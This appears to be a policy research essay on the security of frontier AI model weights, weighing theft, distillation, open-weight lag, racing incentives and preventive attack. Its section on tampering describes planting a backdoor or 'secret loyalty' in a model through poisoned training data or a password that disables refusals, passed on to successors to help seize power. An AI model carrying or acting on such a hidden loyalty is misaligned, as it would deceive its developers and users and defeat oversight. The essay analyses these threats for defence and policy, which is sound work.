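The last route doesn't require anyone to have bad intentions. Suppose a developer has built a very capable model and isn't sure it is aligned, but still wants to get useful work out of it. The developer relies on AI control, which means watching what the model does, limiting what it can reach, and checking its work. These precautions are part of the developer's software and working habits, not the weights, so someone who copies the weights has to rebuild the precautions or do without them.

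Ladish's example was OpenAI's plan at the time to use AI systems about as capable as humans for alignment research. The same systems could do research on making AI more powerful. He asks whether a group under enough pressure to steal them would carry out all the safety plans that came with them or would race ahead.

This route leads to catastrophe only if the model has bad aims or acquires them after the theft. Even a well-aligned model could therefore become dangerous once stolen. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argues in the 80,000 Hours compilation that a thief's own training could ruin the developer's alignment work. A model that shares its developer's aims might refuse to help a thief, so the thief has a reason to retrain it and could do so badly.

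Ladish thinks that people who are willing to steal a model will tend to be less careful with it than the people who built it. This is plausible. Thieves have already shown that they will take large risks. They usually steal because they are behind, so they are in a hurry. They also know less about the model than the people who spent months training and testing it.

The argument that thieves are reckless people weakens as security improves, because careless amateurs and gangs can no longer steal the model and only the best intelligence agencies can. These agencies are disciplined, and their governments don't want to lose control of an AI system. They may still be rushed and unfamiliar with the model's quirks, so I would give those two reasons for concern more weight than recklessness.

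### Tampering with a model

An attacker who can change a model may not need to steal it. The attacker could instead give it a secret loyalty, so that the developer and its customers keep using the model without knowing that it now serves somebody else. In the same compilation, the researcher Tom Davidson argues that people should worry more about this.

An attacker could give a model a secret loyalty by adding examples to its training data, or by replacing the model a company uses with an altered version. The altered model might pursue its hidden aim all the time, or behave normally until it receives a password. A less ambitious attacker could plant a password that only switches off the model's refusals, then use the model for the next stage of the attack.

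The path from there to a catastrophe has these steps:

1. AI systems become roughly as good as human experts at AI research, and a company lets them do most of it.
2. An attacker gives one of these systems a secret loyalty.
3. The system helps to train its successors and passes the loyalty on to them.
4. Companies and governments come to depend on the successors, which then help the attacker seize power.

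The attacker could be a foreign state, an employee, or an AI system with its own aims. This scenario is still hypothetical, and a company that tested its models thoroughly could probably detect a secret loyalty today. That may change as models get better at hiding things. Before then, companies could learn to keep a tamper-proof record of all their training data, prevent anyone from swapping models unnoticed, and test finished models for hidden aims.

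Protecting a model's integrity (preventing tampering) is therefore as important as protecting its confidentiality (preventing theft), and the two need partly different defences. Nevo says RAND's work on model weights dealt specifically with confidentiality. Several of its best measures are designed to stop a large file from getting out. Limiting how fast data can leave a building does not stop someone from slipping a few poisoned examples into the training data, or an employee with permission to change the model from misusing it. A company could make its weights very hard to steal and still be unable to tell whether anyone had tampered with them.

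Developers might also use this kind of tampering to prevent theft. In the same compilation, Allan Dafoe discusses a developer doing this by planting a backdoor (a hidden way to control the model) in its own AI.

### Does anything else matter if the models leak?

Stein-Perlman thinks securing model weights is underrated, even though people already rate it very highly. He makes the boldest claim about these dangers, that "approximately nothing else matters" if the leading developer can't keep critical models from people who won't use them very carefully.

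His reason is that most safety work wouldn't survive a theft. Developers would have to rely on properties of the model that a thief is unlikely to reverse:

| Safety measure | What happens to it after a theft |
|---|---|
| Filters on questions and answers | The thief runs the model without them |
| Control of a model that may be misaligned | It works only if the thief repeats it |
| Training the model to refuse | The thief can remove it cheaply |
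| Unlearning (making the model forget dangerous knowledge) | It may last, unless the thief teaches the knowledge again |
| Alignment | It may last, because few thieves want a model that would turn on them |

It is hard to make a powerful model that is safe in its developer's hands, and Stein-Perlman thinks it is much harder to make one that would still be safe if stolen. He is more hopeful than Karnofsky that a model's alignment would survive a theft. They could both be right, since a thief may damage the model's aims without meaning to.

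Several commenters disagreed with Stein-Perlman, and one of them attacked his logic. Other problems are also sufficient for disaster on their own, such as a failure to learn how to align AI systems far more capable than humans. If nobody solves that, then approximately nothing else matters either, including security. We can put this in a simple formula, on the assumption that a good outcome requires success at both tasks and that the two are independent:

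**Chance of a good outcome** = (chance that security holds) × (chance that alignment succeeds)

If security and alignment each have a 20% chance of succeeding, the chance that both succeed is 4%. Raising either chance to 40% raises the result to 8%, so neither task is more important than the other. Alignment work becomes worthless only if security has no chance of holding. Stein-Perlman would be right in that case, but security work would also be worthless if alignment had no chance of succeeding.

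Another commenter doubted that security has to hold at all, because careful developers might be able to coexist with thieves and outcompete them. Whether they can depends on how much computing power each side has and on the "safety tax", the performance that developers give up to be careful. Suppose careful developers have 90% of the world's computing power, thieves have 10%, and both run the same model. If each percentage point can produce one unit of useful work, and precautions reduce the careful side's output by a fifth, the careful side produces 72 units and the thieves produce 10. That should be plenty if the two sides are competing for money or influence. But if it takes ten units of defence to stop one unit of attack, the careful side needs 100 units and loses. The commenter accepted that the argument fails if attackers have too large an advantage over defenders, and still thought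 that securing model weights was plausibly the most important thing to work on at the margin.

The reply that I find most troubling is that the leading developers may not be much more careful than a thief. One commenter expected all of the likely developers to scale up their models about as fast as they could. Theft would then be bad mainly because one more group would be taking the same gamble, and he didn't think this changed the odds drastically. Whether he is right depends on how dangerous the model is in the hands of its developer. In this table, which uses invented numbers, the thief and the developer each cause a disaster or avoid one independently:

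| Risk from the developer alone | Total risk if the thief is equally careful | Total risk if the thief has a 90% chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 91% |
| 50% | 75% | 95% |
| 90% | 99% | 99% |

A careless thief raises the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 91% if the developer is careful, but adds only nine points if the developer is equally careless. Even nine points is probably too high, because both are running the same model and are likely to suffer from the same faults. Security is therefore worth most when it protects a careful developer.

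Outsiders can't easily tell which developers those are. Stein-Perlman called Anthropic the best of the leading companies on safety, but several people who replied to his posts disagreed that this was worth much. Adam Scholl thought Anthropic's plan made little sense, and another critic saw it taking basically the same actions as its competitors, with "a slight bent towards safety". Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, answered that confidentiality makes it very laborious for employees to discuss such things in public. Ben Pace complained that staff had cited confidentiality even when he asked about safety policies. These comments are opinions, and some are a couple of years old, but they suggest that the rules that protect a company's secrets from thieves can also keep the public from finding out how careful the company is.

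A narrower version of Stein-Perlman's claim still holds. If a model could cause a catastrophe, and it is safe mainly because of how its developer runs it or training that a thief can easily undo, then theft by someone much less careful negates most of the safety work on that model. This applies most strongly to research on AI control, and least to alignment that lasts through retraining.

Imperfect security can still help. Karnofsky thinks a state might still be able to steal a well-guarded model, but it would have to spend more money, take a greater risk of getting caught, and wait months longer. In those months the developer might finish its tests or build a better system, and the thief might fail altogether.

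## How much does theft change if rivals catch up within months?

Suppose a thief copies a leading AI model in January, and in May another company releases an equally good one that anyone can download. The theft gave the thief a four-month head start. From May onwards, the thief has nothing that other people lack, and most of the harm anyone does with such a model would have happened without the theft. So however much harm a stolen model could do in total, guarding it mainly prevents what the thief could do in those four months. This is the best argument that people who want to reduce the risks from AI give security too high a priority.

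The argument works if others catch up quickly and nothing decisive happens before they do. Several groups have measured how long catching up takes, at least for open-weight models, which outsiders can test.

### The lag of open-weight models

Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, compares models on an index that combines many benchmarks (standard tests of ability). *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models already had. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (AISI) and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) cover only hacking. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites an older estimate that varied widely between tasks.

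| Source | Ability | Period or date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Özcan and colleagues, citing a 2024 report | Various tasks | 2024 | 5 to 22 months |
| Epoch AI | General | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI | General | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI | Hacking | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | General | December 2026 | 93 days for the best open-weight model |

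The estimates that cover 2024 range from 3 to 22 months, so the choice of test and method matters. The lag also varies from one advance to the next. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, open-weight models took more than a year to match GPT-4. But the Chinese company DeepSeek published the first really capable open-weight reasoning model, R1, only four months after OpenAI introduced reasoning models.

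Epoch AI's figure of four months is a low estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. Because the scores are uncertain, it recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results and counted the open-weight model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. This means that noisier scores make the lag look shorter. If the open-weight model's best estimate has to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag grows to six months. For example, the Chinese model Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scores 151.6, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scores 153.5. Going by those scores, Kimi K2.6 is at least five months behind.

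The lag may be even longer than six months. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more to the public ones. Leading companies also don't always release their best models, so they may be further ahead than outsiders can measure.

The range in AISI's hacking figure comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. In a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI puts less weight on the simulated attack because it has few tests of that kind. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so they may be slightly more capable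 than their results indicate.

All of these figures give the age of the closed models that today's open-weight models can match. They don't predict how long today's best closed model will stay ahead. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict when open-weight models will repeat the jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found in July that Kimi K3 was still significantly below the newest closed models.

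The latest evidence is mixed. Raschka's figure of 93 days, from 3 December 2026, is for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives the same model 47 points on another general index, compared with 65 for the leading closed model, and suggests that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. The lag seems to be between three and nine months, which is short enough to take the objection seriously.

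### How abilities spread without anyone stealing weights

A reader who replied to Ladish and Heim's 2022 post agreed that keeping states out is extremely hard, but doubted that it mattered much. The reader argued that only a small proportion of the research that advances AI spreads through espionage, and later added that misaligned AI systems obviously shouldn't leak. Nobody can check the proportion, because successful espionage stays secret, but researchers have plenty of other ways to learn what their rivals are doing.

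Researchers at rival companies read one another's papers, gossip, and change jobs. They can also work out a method for themselves once they know it exists. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares this to the four-minute mile, because when one company shows that something is possible, others put much more effort into doing it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, although little information about it was public. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, some with several times less computing power.

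Securing model weights does nothing about any of this. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage supports guarding weights but suspects that protecting a large share of algorithmic secrets would cost too much because they spread so easily.

Distillation is another route, and it has caused the most trouble in 2026. A company sends a rival's stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. It can do this through customer accounts, without seeing the weights, although the rival's terms of service usually forbid it.

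Distillation doesn't require much data by the standards of the field. Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens were enough to distil R1 into smaller models, and that the Chinese company MiniMax may have been able to collect 100 billion from conversations with Anthropic's Claude. But the copy is usually worse than the original. R1 answers 71.5% of questions correctly on GPQA, a test of advanced science. A distilled model that uses nearly as many parameters for each token gets 62.1%, and one that uses about a twenty-fifth as many as R1 gets 33.8%. Distilled models may also do well on the tests their developers care about and worse elsewhere. The Decoder, an AI news site, suggests this might explain why Kimi K3 does poorly on the hardest hacking tasks.

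By April 2026, Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, of distilling Claude. The Japanese @IT article *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* reports that in late July, less than a week after Kimi K3 came out, the White House stepped up its own accusations against Chinese companies and hinted at sanctions and a ban on American firms using Chinese models. Several leading Chinese companies deny that they owe their progress to distillation. In an earlier case, Brundage had seen no conclusive proof that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's o1 to make R1. So far these are mostly claims by interested parties, but distillation plainly works well enough to tempt developers.

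A company could therefore guard its weights perfectly and still lose much of their value to rivals who distil its product. This is a good reason to doubt a programme that protects only the weights, but a weaker reason to doubt information security as a whole, since developers can also make distillation harder by closing suspicious accounts or hiding the model's reasoning. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic described stronger defences in October 2026. Its estimate of nine months assumes that such defences, together with tighter American rules on renting out advanced chips, will slow Chinese developers down. If so, the short lag is partly a result of poor protection, and better protection could lengthen it.

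A thief who copies a model's weights also has a finished model at once, while the other routes to catching up, including distillation, require training. Even a rival that learned every detail of a new method on the day of its release would still have to train a model, which Epoch AI supposes might take three months.

### Unix, cryptography and copied music

RAND argues that protecting models from theft will become more important as models become more capable. Muffett replies in *“Securing Model Weights” considered pointless* that it will become less important, and that the computer industry has already failed in similar attempts to control the source code of the Unix operating system, the spread of cryptography, and the copying of music and films.

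Muffett, who started working on large computers in 1985, thinks Unix is the closest comparison. AT&T owned Unix and gave universities the source code they needed for research under strict legal conditions. People largely ignored those conditions, and enthusiasts hoarded copies and passed them around. This went on from about 1975 to 1995. By then Linux, which anyone could copy and change, had become a credible replacement, and the companies that sold versions of Unix never recovered. Muffett thinks AI is moving much faster. Less than two years after the first public leak of a big company's model, hobbyists were running models with 671 billion parameters on $1,500 computers. He calls RAND's recommendations "great infosec policy" but "utterly useless in the real world" for model weights.

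Linux beat Unix because programmers wrote a substitute, which no amount of security at AT&T could have prevented. Open-weight models threaten closed ones in the same way, so the comparison holds on that point.

It is a less useful guide to how AI secrets would escape. AT&T gave its source code to universities, and a record company sells its music to the public, so thousands of people had copies they could pass on. But customers of a closed AI model never receive the weights. A cryptographic method is short enough to print in an article, which makes it more like an algorithmic secret than several terabytes of weights. Distillation is probably the nearest thing in AI to copying music, because it uses the outputs that the company has to give its customers.

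Muffett's dates also weaken his argument. If a free substitute took twenty years to replace Unix, then AT&T's secret lasted a long time despite the leaks. And his advice, to be open and move fast, is mainly about how to win a market. A firm can follow it with an operating system, but it doesn't help a government decide whether to worry about the theft of a model that could help somebody build a weapon.

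### A stolen model still needs chips

A shortage of computing power limits both rivals who copy models and thieves who steal them. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu (which develops the GLM models) combined. It guesses that distillation makes a tenfold disadvantage several times smaller but doesn't eliminate it. Stolen weights would help a company in that position a lot by saving it a training run it can hardly afford, but it would still have to run the model on its own chips.

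*Open Questions On Open Weights* notes that some people have changed how they see the danger. In 2016, they expected AI to take the form of algorithms that could leak, so that anyone who had one could become a leading developer. Weights alone don't put anyone in that position.

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that stolen weights become less valuable as models rely on more computation at run time. Newer models often reason at length before they answer, and using more computation on each question can improve the results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has 100,000 chips and a thief has 1,000. If each copy of the model needs one chip, the thief can run 1,000 copies, enough for a serious research programme. If each copy needs 100 chips to do its best work, the thief can run only ten. The developer can run a hundred times as many copies as the thief in both cases, but ten copies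 can't do much.

This is a real limit on anyone who wants to use a stolen model to lead the world in AI research. It does little to stop a criminal who wants to carry out one attack. At advertised prices, an attempt at AISI's simulated network attack costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. A large state has chips of its own. And the same abilities soon need less hardware: Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a finding from August 2025 that models small enough for a home computer's graphics card match the best models within a year or less. (These are new, smaller models. The stolen file doesn't shrink.)

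### How much lead does security preserve?

A simple calculation shows why the length of the lag matters so much:

**Average lead preserved** = (fall in the chance of theft) × (lead that a theft would destroy)

Suppose that better security cuts the chance of theft from 50% to 20%, and that a theft wipes out the developer's whole lead. These percentages are only illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones. The table shows how many months of lead the developer keeps on average:

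| Rival's lag | With a 50% chance of theft | With a 20% chance of theft | Preserved by security |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 months | 3.2 months | 1.2 months |
| 9 months | 4.5 months | 7.2 months | 2.7 months |
| 24 months | 12 months | 19.2 months | 7.2 months |

The same improvement in security is worth six times as much against a rival that is 24 months behind as against one that is four months behind. Most thefts would erase only part of the lead. If the theft typically happens halfway through the lead, or the thief needs half the lead to get the model working, the values in the last column fall by half, to 0.6 months for the closest rival.

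Security precautions can also shorten the lead they protect by delaying the developer's own work. A developer that is four months ahead gains nothing on average from this improvement once the delay reaches a month and a half. With a lead of 24 months, it could accept a delay of nine months before it was worse off. A developer with a close rival therefore needs security that is effective and causes little delay.

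The lag to use in the formula depends on the thief. A criminal gang can't train a leading model, so its alternative to theft is the best model it can download, which is three to nine months behind. A company with a strong model may be closer than that. Shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4.5, Brundage wrote that no company was more than a few months ahead of its nearest competitor in the main area of competition. A state can use whatever its own companies have, including unpublished models.

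The lag that matters to gangs also depends on whether companies keep publishing weights. Meta has moved towards closed models, and Epoch AI sees signs that the Chinese company Alibaba is doing the same. @IT reports that companies are waiting longer between announcing a model and publishing its weights, increasingly for commercial reasons. If the best developers stopped publishing weights, the lag for gangs could grow to 24 months or more, even if the leading companies stayed close together. Guarding weights from gangs would then be worth much more than it is now.

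### What a few months could be worth

Using an average such as 1.2 months assumes that every month is equally valuable. People who still give security a high priority mostly think some months will matter far more than others.

They worry most about the period when AI speeds up AI research. Epoch AI thought in April 2026 that the speedup was perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and that this would probably change within a few years. A company with better models and more chips would then improve faster than its rivals, and its lead could grow even if the difference in computing power stayed the same.

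A hypothetical developer is four months ahead of a rival when its newest model triples the pace of its research. The rival, which has no such model, continues at the old pace. After six months, the developer has made progress that would have taken 18 months at the old pace and the rival has made six months' worth, so the gap has grown from four months to 16. If the rival had stolen the model at the start and had enough chips to use it equally well, the theft would have eliminated the whole 16-month gap, which is four times the developer's lead on the day of the theft.

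The example depends on the rival having no good substitute. If the developer sells access to the model, or an open-weight model gives the rival most of the same speed, the gap grows much less. A thief with a tenth of the chips would also fall behind again. The case for security is therefore strongest when a model greatly speeds up research, its developer keeps it to itself, and a well-equipped state is trying to steal it. No such theft is publicly known, and the argument that one would be decisive depends on a forecast.

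Developers do hold models back, though, and this alone makes the published lag understate a thief's lead, because the lag is usually measured from a closed model's release. Suppose a developer uses a model internally for six months before releasing it, and an open-weight equivalent appears four months after the release. Someone who stole the model as soon as it was ready would be ten months ahead of the public. Using ten months instead of four in the calculation above would raise the lead preserved from 1.2 months to 3.

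The programmer who blogs as antirez argues that stolen models also differ from published ones in timing. Companies publish open-weight models after testing them, and after similar models have been available to customers for some time. A closed model can leak before either has happened, and a leak takes only one person with access and bad intentions. He considers open-weight models the mildest of AI's risks and concludes that "the real risk is leaks, not releases". Readers who think he is too relaxed about published models can still accept his point about timing.

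Even a short lead can matter a lot if it gives defenders just enough time to finish a particular job. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which people with access to the best closed models can strengthen their systems before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. Suppose defenders need three months with a new model to find and fix the worst flaws in widely used software. If attackers have to wait four months for an open-weight equivalent, most of those flaws will already be fixed. If a gang steals the model in the first week, it has nearly three months to exploit them.

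But the extra time helps only if defenders use it, and they are often slow. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that attackers can download without stealing anything, could turn public Firefox security fixes that hadn't yet reached users into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. For this kind of attack, getting fixes to users faster would probably protect more people than guarding the newest model.

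Brundage argues that the objection applies only to some models. He grants that many models aren't worth protecting against the strongest attackers, and he values some open-weight releases. But he expects that some weights will always be worth protecting, such as those of a model that cost billions of dollars to train, learned from very sensitive data, or does very sensitive work. Being able to match a general-purpose model months later doesn't help a rival match one trained on military secrets, because the rival doesn't have the secrets. Companies and governments will need ways to protect such models when they arrive. Brundage thinks nobody will know how cheap that protection can become without more research, more trials and more sharing of the results, and he wants governments and companies to start funding this work urgently.

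## Could better security at AI companies increase the danger?

Security does less good if rivals catch up quickly, but it still does some. A more serious objection is that protecting AI models could make a catastrophe more likely. Chaver lists two dangers, concentrated power and a pre-emptive strike. Some people also fear that better security would speed up the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches humans at most intellectual work, or that it would hide AI companies from people who should be watching them.

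### Does security make the race more worth winning?

Peter Jordan (2025), in *Hot Take*, a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares two extremes. If anyone could easily steal any model, training one would bring no profit or military advantage, so hardly anybody would pay for it. AGI would arrive only if some very rich group thought everyone should have it and built it as philanthropy. If nobody could steal a model, whichever company or country reached AGI first could dominate everyone else, so there would be a huge incentive to invest and race. The real world is somewhere in between, and Jordan thinks each step towards the secure extreme makes racing more attractive, because fewer rivals can take what a developer has paid for.

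We can put this in a formula:

**Expected value of winning** = prize × (1 − chance of theft × share of the prize that a theft destroys)

Suppose the prize is worth 100 and loses 80% of its value if someone steals the model. With a 50% chance of theft, winning is worth 60 on average. If better security cuts the chance to 20%, winning is worth 84, so a developer should be willing to pay 40% more for the same chance of winning.

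Another forum post, *increasing model weight security might incentivize racing*, adds that theft makes losing less bad, since the loser won't be without AGI for long. Suppose that after a theft the winner and the loser each have something worth 20, and that a loser who fails to steal the model has nothing:

| Chance of theft | Value of winning | Value of losing | Gain from winning rather than losing |
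|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 | 10 | 50 |
| 20% | 84 | 4 | 80 |

The incentive to win has now grown by 60%. Both sides have more reason to race even if only one improves its security. If an American developer cuts its risk of theft to 20% while its Chinese rival's stays at 50%, the gain from winning rises from 50 to 74 for the American developer and from 50 to 56 for the Chinese one. These numbers are invented, and the post claims only that the effect is plausible, not that security does more harm than good.

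*Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes a related argument about states. It gives two states 3 points each if neither races and 1 point each if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 points and the other gets none, so each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. But the paper argues that a decisive lead is harder to get than people think, partly because other states can steal the leader's weights, so it lowers the 4 to a 3. A state then gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back, though it still does better to race if its rival does. The scores are crude, but if weak security is one reason for the lower score, very strong security could be a reason to raise it again.

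People who want strong security often start from the same fact as Jordan. The *Lock Down the Labs* chapter of *Situational Awareness* warns that an adversary could match trillions of dollars of investment by stealing one file. Jordan argues that this prospect should also discourage anyone from investing the trillions.

### Why do investors pay for models that states could steal?

Jordan himself raises the best evidence against his argument. He thinks states could almost certainly steal models from any of the three biggest developers. If so, his argument implies that nobody will invest much in AGI. But OpenAI had raised $40 billion in its latest funding round, with the explicit goal of building AGI. He says he is confused by this and asks readers for an explanation.

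Investors may think theft is unlikely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) identified no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, although a spy would try to leave no evidence. Investors may also expect to make money from ordinary products long before anyone builds AGI.

The explanation that matters most for Jordan's argument is that a thief gets the model but not the company's customers. A foreign intelligence agency can't easily sell a stolen model to American banks. If a theft would destroy only 10% of a company's profits, cutting the chance of theft from 50% to 20% raises the value of winning by about 3%, from 95 to 98, which would hardly affect how much the company invests. A loss of 80% is more realistic for a government that wants military superiority, because a rival's copy could cancel most of its advantage. Jordan's argument is therefore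 weak for companies that compete for customers and stronger for states. *Against racing to AGI* noted in 2025 that governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced AI, so the argument may become more important if they start to pay for it.

Weak security hasn't stopped companies from building powerful models, so we also have to consider what happens if one is stolen. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a self-described rough research note, reaches the opposite conclusion from Jordan's. Forethought argues that the United States has less need to hurry the further it is ahead of China, and that stronger security "probably reduces racing" because it protects that lead.

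Better security could increase the incentive to compete, as Jordan argues, because advanced AI is worth more to whoever builds it if rivals can't steal it. It could also give the leader more room to slow down, as Forethought argues. The first effect probably matters most when nobody is clearly ahead and governments are deciding whether to join in. Once somebody has a large lead, the second should matter more, provided that the leader uses the extra time for safety. So far, investors have funded AI companies despite weak security, which counts against Jordan's argument.

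The worst time to improve security may be just after a theft. Suppose a company builds a model that greatly speeds up AI research, a rival state steals it, and the company's government then tightens security. Both sides now have the model, and neither can count on stealing what the other builds next. If the company had been secure from the start, it would have kept its lead.

### Does the argument apply to criminals and terrorists?

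Jordan says he has ignored misuse, and that the case for security is much stronger for anyone mainly worried about it. He adds that companies whose models are obviously insecure may decide not to create dangerous abilities, because they realise somebody will misuse them. This seems optimistic. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, research suggests that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers, and companies are building more capable models anyway. The report also points out that thieves lack developers' reputational, legal and commercial reasons for caution.

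Jordan's argument depends on thieves who can compete with the developer, mostly states and large companies. A gang that steals a model to blackmail hospitals takes very little of the developer's prize, so keeping the gang out gives the developer hardly any extra reason to race. Someone who accepts the whole argument can therefore still support enough security to stop criminals and terrorists. The disagreement is about stopping states, which is much harder.

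### Who has the power if nothing leaks?

If nobody can steal the best model, whoever controls it may have abilities that nobody else has. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes a speculative scenario in which AI improves so fast that the first project to build AGI determines what happens to the world next. The project could give up that power by publishing its models or handing the weights to political leaders, but only if it chose to.

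Security could also concentrate power by giving governments a reason to merge the West's AGI projects into one. A single project would have fewer separate systems to defend and better access to government expertise. If three companies each have an independent 10% chance of suffering a theft, the chance of at least one theft is 27%, compared with 10% for a single project with the same risk as each company. But Forethought thinks a single project might provoke earlier and more serious attacks, which could cancel out this advantage. The project could also grow so large that it had more people and buildings to protect than the separate companies did.

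Forethought worries mainly that a single project would make a coup easier. There would be no competing Western project with similar models, and fewer independent experts who could discover that somebody had given the project's model a secret loyalty. The project would also have no commercial reason to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have only weaker ones. Because it would work so closely with the government, there would be fewer independent centres of power to resist a small group that tried to take control. Forethought's best guess is that centralisation would be bad overall, mainly for these reasons, but it is very unsure.

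This is a good argument against merging the projects, but a weaker one against security. A government could require strong security from several companies or provide it for them, and new technology could make it cheaper. Theft is also a bad way to share power, since it benefits spies and criminals rather than voters, courts or journalists. Some security measures would also make a coup harder. If several people have to approve every change to a model, and the system keeps a permanent record of each one, a chief executive can't quietly give the model a secret loyalty.

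Governments could still use security as an excuse to keep everyone else out. Forethought suggests that a single project could let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them. But it warns that the project could go back on this policy fairly easily, because the project's survival wouldn't depend on it.

### Would a rival attack first?

A state might try to destroy the leading model if it can't steal that model or build its own. Suppose its leaders rate the harm to their state at 100 if it falls behind and 70 if it attacks. If they have a 50% chance of stealing the model in time, the expected harm from waiting is 50, so they wait. If better security lowers that chance to 20%, the expected harm from waiting rises to 80, and attacking looks better.

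Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, base a theory of deterrence on this kind of threat. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. They expect that no great power will let a rival be the only one with superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Such an AI would threaten other states' survival whether the rival kept control of it or lost control. If every state knows that others would sabotage a bid for dominance, none of them should try. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how the sabotage could escalate:

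1. Spies read a developer's messages and find out what it is building.
2. Hackers or insiders steal the weights or secretly spoil the training.
3. Cyberattacks openly disable data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Military strikes destroy them.
5. The conflict spreads to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Ordinary information security makes the mildest of these actions harder but doesn't protect against missile strikes. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if the leading projects could resist hacking and sabotage, deterrence would depend solely on the threat of missile strikes and would be dangerously unstable. A state might wrongly believe that its rival was training a very advanced model in a particular data centre, perhaps because the rival had started to hide its work. If it fired on the data centre, it would risk nuclear war.

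Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want states to agree not to fortify their data centres, since even rumours of fortification could cause alarm. They compare fortification to building defences against nuclear missiles. Those defences could have tempted one side to strike first, and the United States and the Soviet Union limited them by treaty in 1972.

They still want companies to protect their weights, but only well enough to stop well-resourced terrorists and employees who would leak a model for ideological reasons. This is roughly RAND's SL3. They think trying to keep out the most capable states would be ineffective and would raise the risk of escalation. They also think a public leak of a model that could help someone make weapons of mass destruction may be a far greater threat than theft by a rival superpower. Terrorists could get the leaked model and are much more likely than a superpower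 to make biological weapons with it.

Critics doubt that deterrence by sabotage would work. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that it requires states to see one another's progress, which is harder than Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend the theory in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. The theory holds that states would probably make such threats anyway if a rival's project seemed to endanger their survival. If so, anyone planning strong security has to consider how rivals will react, whether or not deterrence is a good policy.

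Protecting a model from theft is different from protecting a data centre from sabotage. A limit on how fast data can leave the building doesn't protect the cooling system or the power lines. A rival state could therefore still stop a company's training even if the company's weights were very hard to steal. The two kinds of protection do overlap, because a hacker who can copy the weights may also be able to alter them, so blocking theft also blocks some quieter kinds of sabotage.

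The risk of an attack also depends on what leaders believe. Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* examines what could tempt a state to go to war over AGI. The newsletter Import AI summarizes whether the race makes war more likely as "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI". Leaders who expect AI to be just another useful technology wouldn't start a war over a model they couldn't steal.

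CNAS, the American think tank that published *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), suggested military strikes on Chinese data centres to prevent China from reaching AGI first, according to the OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026). Critics widely called this reckless, the OECD reports. Data centres have also become targets in ordinary wars. Iran attacked Amazon facilities in Bahrain and the Emirates during its conflict with the United States in March 2026.

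### What do we lose when nobody can look inside?

Espionage sometimes makes a race less dangerous. A developer that learns its rival is two years behind has less reason to skip safety tests, and governments that have agreed to limit AI can use spies to check whether others are complying. Without this information, states may prepare for the worst. Suppose two rivals are evenly matched, but each thinks the other has a one-in-four chance of being far ahead. Both may speed up as a precaution, and each will then see the other speeding up and become more worried.

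But espionage is reassuring only when the news is good. If spies report that a rival has nearly built superintelligence, they could cause the attack that everyone wanted to avoid. And unlike spies who count a rival's missiles, spies who copy a model's weights bring home the model itself as well as information about it. It would be better to find a way for states to learn how far ahead their rivals are without stealing anything.

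Secrecy can also slow down safety research. *implications of the ai security gap* argues that most of this research involves prodding the most intelligent model available to see how it responds, and that strong security keeps many researchers away from that model. Researchers who still have access must wait for approval before they run certain experiments or use certain tools, so they learn more slowly.

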